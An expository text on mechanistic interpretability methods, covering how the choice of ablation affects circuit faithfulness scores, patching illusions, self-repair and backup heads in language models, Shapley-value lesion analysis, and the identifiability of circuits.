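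In the example at the start of this section, suppose the activation is 2.4 on half of the inputs and 2.6 on the other half, and the loss is the squared change in output. The best constant is then the mean, 2.5, but it can differ from the mean when a later component responds nonlinearly. Suppose an activation is 0 on 90% of prompts and 20 on the rest, and a later component switches on whenever the activation exceeds 1. The mean is 2, so mean ablation switches the later component on for every prompt, which is wrong for 90% of them.

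| Replacement | Steady activation: average squared change in output | Switch: share of prompts in the wrong state |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 25.04 | 10% |
| Mean | 0.04 | 90% |
| Resample (random prompt) | 0.08 | 18% |
| Optimal constant | 0.04 | 10% |

Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. They attribute all of the excess damage to spoofing, since the optimal constant carries no more information about the prompt than the other replacements but does less damage. If they are right, most of the damage researchers usually measure when they ablate a typical component comes from spoofing rather than from the loss of the component's information. However, the median component matters little on this task,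 so these are ratios between small quantities and may not hold for the heads that matter most.

Optimal ablation makes tests of necessity stricter and tests of sufficiency more lenient. If the model fails even when a component is replaced with the best possible constant, it must need information that the component carries about individual prompts, which is strong evidence that the component is necessary. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, the researcher replaces everything outside it. The optimal constants help the circuit perform as well as any constants can, and they may supply some of what the excluded components normally provide. For example, if every prompt in a task had the same answer, a constant could supply it. Resampling from random prompts has the opposite bias, because the extra damage it does makes single components look more necessary and whole circuits look less sufficient.

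This bias matters for Li and Janson's results on whole circuits. On IOI, the best circuits they found with 1,000 connections had a loss 32% lower under optimal ablation than under replacement from matched prompts, and 88% lower than under ordinary resampling. They take this to mean that small circuits explain more of the model's behaviour than researchers had thought. They also tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand. A search could reduce its loss by only 29% under optimal ablation without making the circuit larger, but by 84–85% under the other ablations with fewer connections. Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation must be the better measure because the hand-traced circuit probably contains the important components. That may be true, but it assumes that the circuit is roughly right, which is what a faithfulness test is supposed to establish.

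The replacement also affects where denoising experiments locate a behaviour. ROME's search for facts corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's input vectors. Li and Janson repeated this kind of search in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, with an optimal constant in place of the noise. They restored five neighbouring attention layers at a time at the last token. Importance appeared concentrated in fewer layers than with noise. With noise, the best group recovered 20.2% of the lost probability of the right answer, while groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. With the constant, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%.

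### Published circuits under other ablations

In 2024, Miller and colleagues reviewed seven well-known studies and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. The studies differed in the size of the units, whether they ablated components or connections, the replacement value, the token positions, whether they noised or denoised, and whether they intervened on the circuit or on everything outside it. Miller and colleagues then tested several published circuits under alternative procedures.

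Wang and colleagues got a score of 87% for the IOI circuit by mean-ablating the heads outside it, treating each token position separately. Miller and colleagues changed one detail of this method at a time.

- **Components or connections.** The published diagram shows only some of the connections between the circuit's heads. Ablating whole heads leaves the other connections between them intact. When Miller and colleagues also cut those connections, the average score rose to nearly 150%, according to their post. The circuit in the diagram is therefore a much poorer match to the model than the one that Wang and colleagues tested.
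- **Mean or resample.** Resampling from the three-name sentences gave lower scores than averaging over them. The difference was statistically significant for heads but not for connections.
- **Token positions.** The scores fell when Miller and colleagues ablated every position instead of only those outside the circuit.
- **Sentences in the average.** Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven sentences per template. The score kept rising as Miller and colleagues added more. They suggest in the post that an average over a few sentences still pushes the model towards particular wrong names.
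- **Order of the names.** The score was consistently higher for sentences that begin "When John and Mary" than for those that begin "When Mary and John", where John is the name that occurs again.

The result also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the model has a logit difference of 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, and the circuit has 2 and 4. Both average 3, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Dividing first gives 200% and 80%, which average to 140%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and their circuit scores substantially higher if one divides first.

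The second method also shows how much the circuit's performance varies. On some prompts the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit that averages 87% may therefore match the model poorly on most prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

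They found similar problems with two other circuits. The docstring circuit did much better under mean ablation than resample ablation when they cut connections, and much worse when they kept only the token positions that its discoverers had specified. The other circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they resampled everything outside this circuit, its accuracy was 0%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The contrast prompts always named an athlete from a different sport, so the replacement activations pushed the model towards a specific wrong answer. The original study aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find every part needed for the answer, so this result does not refute it. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with both types of replacement, as expected from that study.

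The Tracr model that computes the proportion of tokens that are "x" contains a real counterpart to the activation between 2.4 and 2.6. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, while resampling replaces each position with an identical one. The correct circuit therefore includes the connection under zero ablation but not under resampling.

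Conmy and colleagues judged three search methods on two Tracr models by whether they found the zero-ablation circuit, although all three searched with resampling or an approximation to it. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuits to match the ablation used in the searches, and made all the methods work on connections, all three recovered the circuits perfectly. The methods had apparently failed only because the test didn't match the searches. So although a reference circuit found with a different ablation is independent of the search, disagreement with it doesn't show that the search was wrong.

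### When the worse circuit gets the better score

If every ablation ranked circuits in the same order, the differences between their scores would matter less. Geng and colleagues tested this by comparing circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit would normally preserve more of the model's behaviour. They call a pair misranked if

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{and} \quad F_a(W) > F_a(B)$$

Here $Q$ is how often a circuit gives the same answer as the full model on new prompts or, in the year-completion task, how often it gives a valid year. $B$ is the circuit in each pair with the better $Q$, and $W$ is the other. $F_a$ is the faithfulness score under ablation $a$, based on KL divergence. Resample ablation produced the 4% to 8% of misranked pairs reported earlier for altered versions of published circuits, and the other replacements usually produced more.

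| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Year completion | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On year completion with zero ablation, choosing the circuit with the better faithfulness score was slightly worse than tossing a coin. When the choice was wrong, the chosen circuit gave a valid year 25.5 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit. But zero ablation wasn't always the least reliable method. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with altered versions of it, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of pairs and zero ablation misranked 3.9%.

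Under resample ablation, the share of misranked pairs among automatically found circuits was 13.2% for a learned mask, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. Pairs are easier to misrank when both circuits are about equally good, which may explain why EAP-IG had the highest rate despite doing best in the MIB benchmark. Its IOI circuits agreed with the model on 98% of new prompts on average, and the circuits in its misranked pairs differed by only 1.1 points.

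Many of the other errors under resampling are also small. Each circuit was run on 100 new prompts with three replacement prompts each, so in most tasks the smallest possible difference is one answer in 300, or 0.33 points. Among the altered versions of published circuits, at least a quarter of the misranked pairs differed by no more than that. About one in nine differed by 5 points or more, too much to call a near-tie.

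The comparison between ablations has a more serious limitation, because $Q$ also depends on an ablation. Geng and colleagues always used resampling for it, which gave the faithfulness scores from resampling an advantage over the others. If they had used zeros, some of the circuits now called "worse" might have been called "better". The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% shows that zeroing and resampling can rank the same circuits very differently, but not that resampling ranks them correctly. The errors under resampling are better evidence against the faithfulness score, because both measurements used the same replacement.

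Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit still compute normally, but they receive replaced signals from outside it. A circuit may then score well because it tolerates those signals, not because it does what the model normally does.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the automated searches, including searches on ten InterpBench models with built-in circuits. Each pair differed by at least 0.5 points and was misranked on two sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored the normal signals on some connections outside the circuits, then recalculated both faithfulness scores. They tried up to 50 selections of connections per pair, using one set of prompts to find a selection that reversed the ranking and the other to confirm it. This corrected 96 of the 100 rankings. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the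 available groups of connections, typically 17 connections, was enough.

The experiment shows that replaced signals can determine which circuit scores better, since nothing else changed. It is less clear how much of the misranking they explain. With 50 attempts per pair, some selections might reverse a close ranking regardless of its cause. Measuring how often the same procedure reverses correct rankings would help answer this. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that restored signals might give a circuit information it could not compute itself, so they offer restoration as a diagnosis rather than a new score.

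The restored connections may have been permissive, like the songbirds' Nif, or they may carry information that belongs in the explanation. Restoring a connection improves the circuit's performance in either case, so we can't tell from the experiment which is true.

### Activations outside the normal range

Resampling can produce unnatural combinations of activations, even though every replacement value comes from a real run, because the replacement may not fit the values around it. Similarly, pairing one person's height with another's weight may give a combination that no real person has.

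Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that it is hard to keep replacement activations within the range a network normally produces. Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers, and all its normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge of the circle. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. They show that swapping individual numbers will eventually produce a point outside the normal region unless that region is a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

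Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move activations from their normal values. The first method shifts an activation along the average difference between two groups, the second replaces it with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the third is distributed alignment search. In all three cases, the altered activations were further from the normal ones than samples of normal activations were from each other. They cite other experiments that make much larger changes, multiplying feature values by as much as 15.

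An abnormal activation doesn't always invalidate a result. If the next step multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the intervention adds a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

The later layers receive exactly what they would have received without $v$. Grant and colleagues call such a change harmless for claims about the overall computation, though it could still mislead someone studying the individual multiplications inside that step.

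A change can be harmful if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use for the prompt. The output may then match the researcher's prediction for the wrong reason. The intervention may also alter behaviour that the experiment never checks. Whether a change is harmful depends on the claim being tested, because an unusual pathway is less of a problem for showing that the model *can* produce an answer than for showing how it normally does so.

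### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a case in which patching appears to find where a model stores a variable but actually creates the effect. It can occur when researchers patch only one direction within a component's activation and leave the rest unchanged. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from prompt $A$ into prompt $B$ gives

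$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ measure how far the two activations extend along $v$.

The illusion needs two directions. The first differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the model uses it. Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second could change the output but has the same value on both prompts, so they call it dormant. Neither direction explains why the model responds differently to the two prompts. The trouble comes from a direction halfway between them:

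$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\right)$$

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the output depends only on the second. The activation is (2, 0) on prompt A and (−2, 0) on prompt B, so this component contributes nothing to the output on either prompt. The direction halfway between the two axes is (1, 1)/√2, and the activations' values along it are √2 for A and −√2 for B. Replacing B's value with A's raises it by 2√2, which adds (2, 2) to B's activation and produces (0, 2). The component's contribution to the output rises from 0 to 2. The patch has used a difference in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second, which never changes in normal runs.

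If the researcher had patched the whole activation instead, B would have received (2, 0) and the output would not have changed. An effect that appears when someone patches part of a component, but not when they patch all of it, is therefore a warning sign.

Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They applied distributed alignment search to an MLP layer that contributes very little to the published circuit and found a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names. Patching that direction changed the model's answer as if the positions had changed. Distributed alignment search is especially vulnerable because it selects directions by their effect on the output, whether or not that effect goes through a pathway the model normally uses.

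Their finding is also relevant to ROME and similar methods of editing facts, because patching one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight change ROME makes. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that did not store the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits succeed whether or not the fact appears to be stored in the edited layer. If so, a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored the original fact.

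Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the same mathematics allows another interpretation. In the example, the activation could contain two meaningful directions, (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, which contribute +1 and −1 to the output on prompt A and the reverse on prompt B. Patching one direction would then stop the two contributions from cancelling out. They consider this implausible as a general account because almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair, even if the layer has no role in the task.

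Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept, and that the examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection has some force if a direction is rejected merely for having a disconnected part, since many directions in an MLP's activation have a part that later layers ignore. A better check is to remove that part and patch again. In the example, only (0, 1) remains. Both prompts have the value 0 along it, so the effect disappears. If the effect had survived, the direction would have contained something that differs between the prompts and reaches the output.

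Makelov and colleagues still accept subspace patching in some cases. They also found a direction that does seem to carry the position of the names in the IOI circuit. They supported this with further experiments on how the model uses the direction, guided by Wang and colleagues' earlier findings about the heads involved. They argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion than directions inside an MLP.

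Grant and colleagues try to prevent such problems during the search. They add a term to the training objective of distributed alignment search that penalises altered activations that differ from normal ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this brought the activations closer to normal without reducing the method's accuracy. They present it as a first step. It can't be a complete remedy, because misranking also occurs when every replacement is an activation from a real prompt, as in resampling. Of the 100 misranked pairs that Geng and colleagues selected, 50 came from resampling, and restoring some of the original signals reversed the ranking in 49 of them.

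## What if other components take over or hide each other's effects?

Even with an ideal replacement value, removing a component may not show how much it matters, because the result also depends on what the other components do. Suppose a behaviour scores 1 when it works and 0 when it fails. If either of two components, A and B, is enough to produce it, as with the cash register's scanner and keypad, removing one of them leaves the score at 1. If the behaviour needs both, as with the adding unit and the display, removing either one lowers the score to 0.

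If we add up the costs of the single removals, we get 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second. Yet each pair is worth exactly 1, because the score falls from 1 to 0 when both members are gone. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, avoids this miscount. It adds the components back one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average change in score when it arrives. If $v(S)$ is the score with only the components in $S$ present, A's value is

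$$\gamma_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(AB) - v(B)\big]$$

When either component is enough, this is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1), or ½. When the behaviour needs both, it is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0), which is also ½. B's value is the same as A's in each case. To tell the cases apart, we need a second quantity, the interaction between the two:

$$I_{AB} = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

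| Case | Cost of removing A alone | Shapley value of A, and of B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | ½ | −1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | ½ | +1 |
| Each adds half the score | ½ | ½ | 0 |

A single importance score can't show whether two components are both needed for a behaviour or either one is enough, even if it divides the credit fairly. This matters for disabling the behaviour, because removing one component works only if both are needed.

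### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The backup heads in the IOI circuit are an example of redundancy, which Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Ablating the three name movers alone changes the logit difference by only 0.28, from a baseline of 2.57. Ablating them together with the eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

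McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

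The later layers compensated for the loss. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 caused those in layer 20 to contribute more to the answer. The name "Hydra effect" comes from the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLPs normally lower the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less when the attention layer that had raised it was ablated. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

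Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads might result from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so the effect doesn't require it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training might occasionally break components by accident, which would encourage robustness as dropout does, but they have no evidence for this.

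They also use a toy model to show that an ablation can have no effect for two different reasons. Suppose a component adds $x$ to the output. In the first case, a later component cancels whatever the first one adds, so the output is 0 with or without the first component. In the second, a later component does nothing while the first is working and supplies $x$ when it is missing, so the output is always $x$. Ablating the first component has no effect in either case, even though it normally produces the whole output in the second case and none of it in the first.

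### What produces the repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair outside narrow sets of prompts. They ablated single attention heads in several model families, using text from the models' training data, and defined self-repair as the part of the expected drop in the correct token's logit that doesn't occur. If a head contributes 0.5 to that logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

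Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain self-repair, and identified two that contribute to it.

**Rescaling.** Before a transformer computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number makes everything else larger. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes everything else 2% larger. The logit becomes 1.02 × 14.5, or 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has compensated for the missing head.

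Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens on which each head has its largest direct effects and roughly estimated that rescaling made up for about 30% of those effects on average. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is usually smaller than the direct effect. The replacement value matters here too. For one head in Pythia-160M, ablation raised the scale on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero.

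Some neurons in late MLPs counteract what earlier heads write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but they differed between prompts. For one head, even the neuron that appeared most often among the ten strongest did so on only 16% of the tokens examined.

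The meaning of a small ablation effect depends on which mechanism is involved. If a backup takes over, the ablation understates what the head does in the intact model. If a neuron was already cancelling 70% of the head's output before the ablation, the fall of 0.3 correctly measures the head's net contribution, and the direct effect of 1 overstates it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is opposition of this kind, already present before anyone ablates anything. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of just removing this signal, they varied it. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 leaves the signal at its normal value, −1 gives it the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway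 between. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right verdict. A backup that switches on only when the signal is lost should have a flat response up to some point and then rise. They instead found approximately straight lines:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

If $\text{own}$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is −2, the component contributes −1 in the normal model, which counts against the verdict. At a dose of 0 it contributes +1, so it appears to compensate, although it follows the same rule in both cases.

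Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later components and found reliable slopes for 68, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach fitted the pattern, and all seven opposed the signal. They acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well, and that the lines fail beyond a dose of −1. They chose the 81 components because these promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the repair they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, which suggests that the mix of mechanisms depends on the task and the components.

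Components often oppose each other in normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one wrote in five of the seven model families they studied. The pattern is absent at the start of training and develops gradually. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. But GPT-2 is one of the two families without the pattern, so this kind of correction can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit.

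*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures separately how much of the repair comes from weaker suppression and how much from other components contributing more. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the increased contributions supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair. With 20 or more ablated, they supplied at least twice as much as the weaker suppression did. A list of the components that suppress the answer in the intact model would therefore leave out components responsible for much of the repair. This doesn't refute Ahmad and colleagues, because a component with a negative slope can go from opposing an answer to supporting it.

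Two further results make it unlikely that self-repair is only a side effect of crude ablation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also found it after quantization, which stores weights at lower precision and leaves the damaged heads active. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in an image model with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the ablated block computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, not only on the disturbance's size.

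### Finding a dormant backup

A perfect backup does nothing until the primary component fails, so measurements of single components in the intact model can't distinguish it from a useless one. Gong and colleagues prove this for scores based on a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. Their remedy is to measure each candidate twice:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ after } S \text{ is gone} - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ alone}$$

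Here $S$ is the set of primary components and $u$ is the candidate. If $S$ contains only the cash register's scanner, the keypad scores high and the beeper scores zero.

Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads by growth. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Wang and colleagues had also identified the backups by removing the name movers. Two other tests give better evidence. When Gong and colleagues removed different sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the ranking no longer picked out the backups. When they removed the name movers and held the top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond, the model's performance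 fell sharply.

The method needs a primary set of components to start from. It can show that a circuit is incomplete, but if the original search missed both members of a redundant pair, removing the circuit may not reveal either one.

### Causes that single removals miss

Philosophers of causation have names for these patterns, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies them to neural networks. Most interpretability experiments rely on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. This idea leads to odd conclusions when an effect has more than one sufficient cause.

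Suppose two children throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by the counterfactual test neither broke it. This problem, called overdetermination, could occur in a network if two neurons each send a signal of 3 to a third neuron whose output can't exceed 3. Removing only one of the signals wouldn't change the third neuron's output.

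In pre-emption, one cause produces an effect before a second cause can, as when two rocks are thrown at a bottle and the first to arrive breaks it. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples. He argues that ablating components one at a time will find the first cause and miss the backup. This is true only if the backup compensates imperfectly. If it compensates completely, ablating the first cause has no effect and the search misses both.

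Pre-emption is well documented in language models, but Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large ones. When several components promote the same answer, their contributions usually add up, so removing any one of them leaves a measurable trace. (Separate groups of neurons that can each flip an answer, which the next section describes, raise a related problem.)

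A second difficulty is that counterfactual dependence isn't always transitive. In a standard example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. The same can happen in a network. Suppose that A adds 1 to B and subtracts 1 from C, and the output is B + C. Removing A changes B, and changing B alone would change the output, but removing A leaves the output unchanged because the changes to B and C cancel.

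A search that keeps only components with an effect on the output will omit some that explain how the others work. In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found a circuit for continuing numbered lists. It contained a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no connections leading into that feature. Mueller repeated the search but measured effects on that feature's activation instead of the model's output. He found earlier features for particular numbers, which fed into features for lists of numbers and then features for increasing sequences. The search also returned features for numbered citations, which probably reflected the sample of text more than the general behaviour. Keeping every component that affects another would make the explanation too large to understand.

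The philosopher J. L. Mackie's term "INUS condition" describes a component that is neither simply necessary nor simply sufficient. INUS stands for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient set. The cash register's scanner, adding unit, display and power supply are together sufficient to produce a total. The scanner is insufficient alone, but it is a necessary part of this set because the other three can't produce a total without it. The set is unnecessary because the keypad could replace the scanner.

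Nachev, Rees and Frackowiak (2019), in *Lost in translation*, argue that damage to a large network, artificial or biological, grows with the number of units lost and depends much less on which ones they are, so there may be no critical unit and no clear ranking. If this were true of language models, choosing a few essential components would be a mistake. But the evidence from language models doesn't support such an extreme view. For example, ablating the language units that AlKhamissi and colleagues located did far more damage than ablating random ones.

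Nachev and colleagues have a stronger case when they doubt that robust systems keep idle parts in reserve. Rushing and Nanda report that the IOI circuit's "backup" heads also act as name movers on a wider range of text. The label "backup" describes their role on one kind of prompt, and a researcher who tested other prompts might call the same heads primary.

### Lesioning a network that plays Space Invaders

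Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and multiple lesions in a network small enough to study thoroughly, with 19 neurons and 51 connections. The network plays Space Invaders, an arcade game in which the player shoots descending aliens and dodges their fire. Twelve input neurons receive a compressed description of two frames of the game, and six output neurons each stand for an action. The researchers used an algorithm that imitates evolution to develop both the wiring and the weights. The network's average score was 337, compared with 148 for random actions and 1,652 for a human. It scored only 175 with random noise as input, so it had learned something about the game.

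Fakhar and Hilgetag first removed every neuron and every connection one at a time, and had the network play 8,192 games after each removal. Removing either of two input neurons, labelled −1 and −9, did considerable damage, while removing neuron 0 did almost none. Yet the connection whose removal did the most damage was the one from neuron 0 to itself. This is puzzling because removing neuron 0 also removes all 11 of its connections, including that loop.

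They then estimated Shapley values from about 70,000 combinations of lesions. Neuron 0 now ranked first among the neurons, and its loop ranked first among the connections. The connection from input neuron −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative value, even though removing it alone had made little difference.

To find out why, Fakhar and Hilgetag watched the network's activity during play. Neuron 0 represents doing nothing. Neuron −4 excites it, and the loop suppresses it. Without the loop, neuron 0 overrides the other actions and the player stops moving. If the input from neuron −4 is also missing, there is nothing to suppress and the network plays normally. A second lesion thus reverses the effect of the first, as in Sprague's cats.

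| Loop on neuron 0 | Input from neuron −4 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Normal play |
| Present | Removed | Normal play |
| Removed | Present | Player freezes |
| Removed | Removed | Normal play |

Scoring normal play as 1 and freezing as 0 reproduces the pattern of Shapley values. Adding the loop changes the score by 0 if it comes before the input and by +1 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is ½. Adding the input changes the score by −1 if it comes before the loop and by 0 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is −½. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 = +1. Two components that are both needed also have an interaction of +1, but here the network plays normally without either. Even an interaction score can therefore mislead someone who doesn't look at the individual results behind it.

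The experiment is strong evidence that single lesions can hide how a network works, but weaker evidence that the Shapley ranking is the right one. The input has a negative value because it does harm when the loop is missing, though it is harmless in the intact network. The table also doesn't explain why neuron 0 ranked first among the neurons, since removing it takes away both the loop and the input. Removing it alone did almost no harm, so its high value must come from networks that had already lost other neurons.

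Fakhar and Hilgetag also found that two measures can agree even when neither is right about importance. They measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between neurons' activity. The lesions that changed the correlations most also tended to lower the score most. This agreement doesn't confirm the single-lesion ranking, because both measures came from the same one-at-a-time lesions and missed the same interactions. The changes in correlation were unrelated to the Shapley values.

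### The cost of testing combinations

With $n$ components there are $2^n$ possible combinations to test. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) studied eight brain regions in each hemisphere, which have 256 combinations. The 19 neurons of the Space Invaders network have about 520,000, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Even the brain study had far too few patients to cover every combination, with fewer than 80 for each hemisphere. The researchers trained a statistical model on those patients and used it to predict the effects of all 256 combinations, including many that no patient had.

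A researcher can run new combinations of a neural network's components but has to sample them. The researcher adds the components one by one in many random orders, records how the score changes with each addition, and averages the changes for each component. In the example of two redundant components, each order gives A either 0 or 1, so the standard error after 1,000 orders is about 0.016. A thousand orders would take about 144,000 runs per prompt for GPT-2 small's heads, which is practical for a small model, and about 32 million for its roughly 32,000 connections. Zavaglia and colleagues describe sampling as suitable for up to about 100 elements.

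Shapley values give equal weight to every stage of the rebuilding, a more basic problem that sampling doesn't fix. On average, only one order in 144 tests a given head in GPT-2 small with all the other heads in place. In half of the orders, at least half of the other heads are missing, and the model may produce nonsense. Shapley values divide credit fairly, but much of that credit is based on a head's effect in badly damaged models, which aren't what we want to explain.

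Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is also hard. Suppose a behaviour survives with component A alone, or with B and C together. A search that removes components one at a time, as ACDC removes connections, might discard A first. It must then keep both B and C, so the result looks minimal even though it is twice the size of the smallest circuit. In the Space Invaders network, a search that tested the loop first would keep it, then discard the input from neuron −4, leaving a loop that no longer does anything.

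No efficient method can be expected to avoid such mistakes in every network. Suppose that a behaviour requires many signals and each component supplies several of them. The smallest circuit is then the smallest set of components that together supply every signal. Finding it is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. Particular networks may be much easier than the worst case, but a search that finishes quickly may not have found the smallest circuit.

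Researchers can still test selected combinations. Mueller recommends greedy searches over sets of components, and activating components where they are normally inactive, which can expose a cause that an ablation would miss. Once someone has proposed a primary set, Gong and colleagues' method needs two runs per candidate for each prompt, plus two shared runs. Without such a set, researchers could remove each pair of heads in turn, which takes 10,296 runs per prompt in GPT-2 small. This would reveal the heads behind a behaviour that has one backup route, but could miss them if there are two.

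## Can different sets of components pass the same test?

If a network can produce a behaviour with component A alone, or with B and C together, both sets would pass a test of sufficiency. Finding one would not show a researcher that the other exists. If this is common in real networks, a circuit that passes is only one possible explanation of the behaviour, and phrases like "the IOI circuit" are too strong, because the test doesn't show that there is only one.

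Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine its value. Suppose that $y = (a + b)x$, and measurements show that $y$ is always $5x$. Then $a + b$ must be 5, but $a$ could be 2 and $b$ 3, or $a$ could be 4 and $b$ 1. We could never find out which by taking more measurements of $x$ and $y$, but we could by setting $a$ to zero and measuring again. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to neural networks. It calls an explanation of a given behaviour identifiable if no other explanation of that behaviour meets the field's criteria.

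### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for each input whether it is 1 while the other is 0. The two methods give the same final answers but different intermediate results, so it makes sense to ask which one a network uses.

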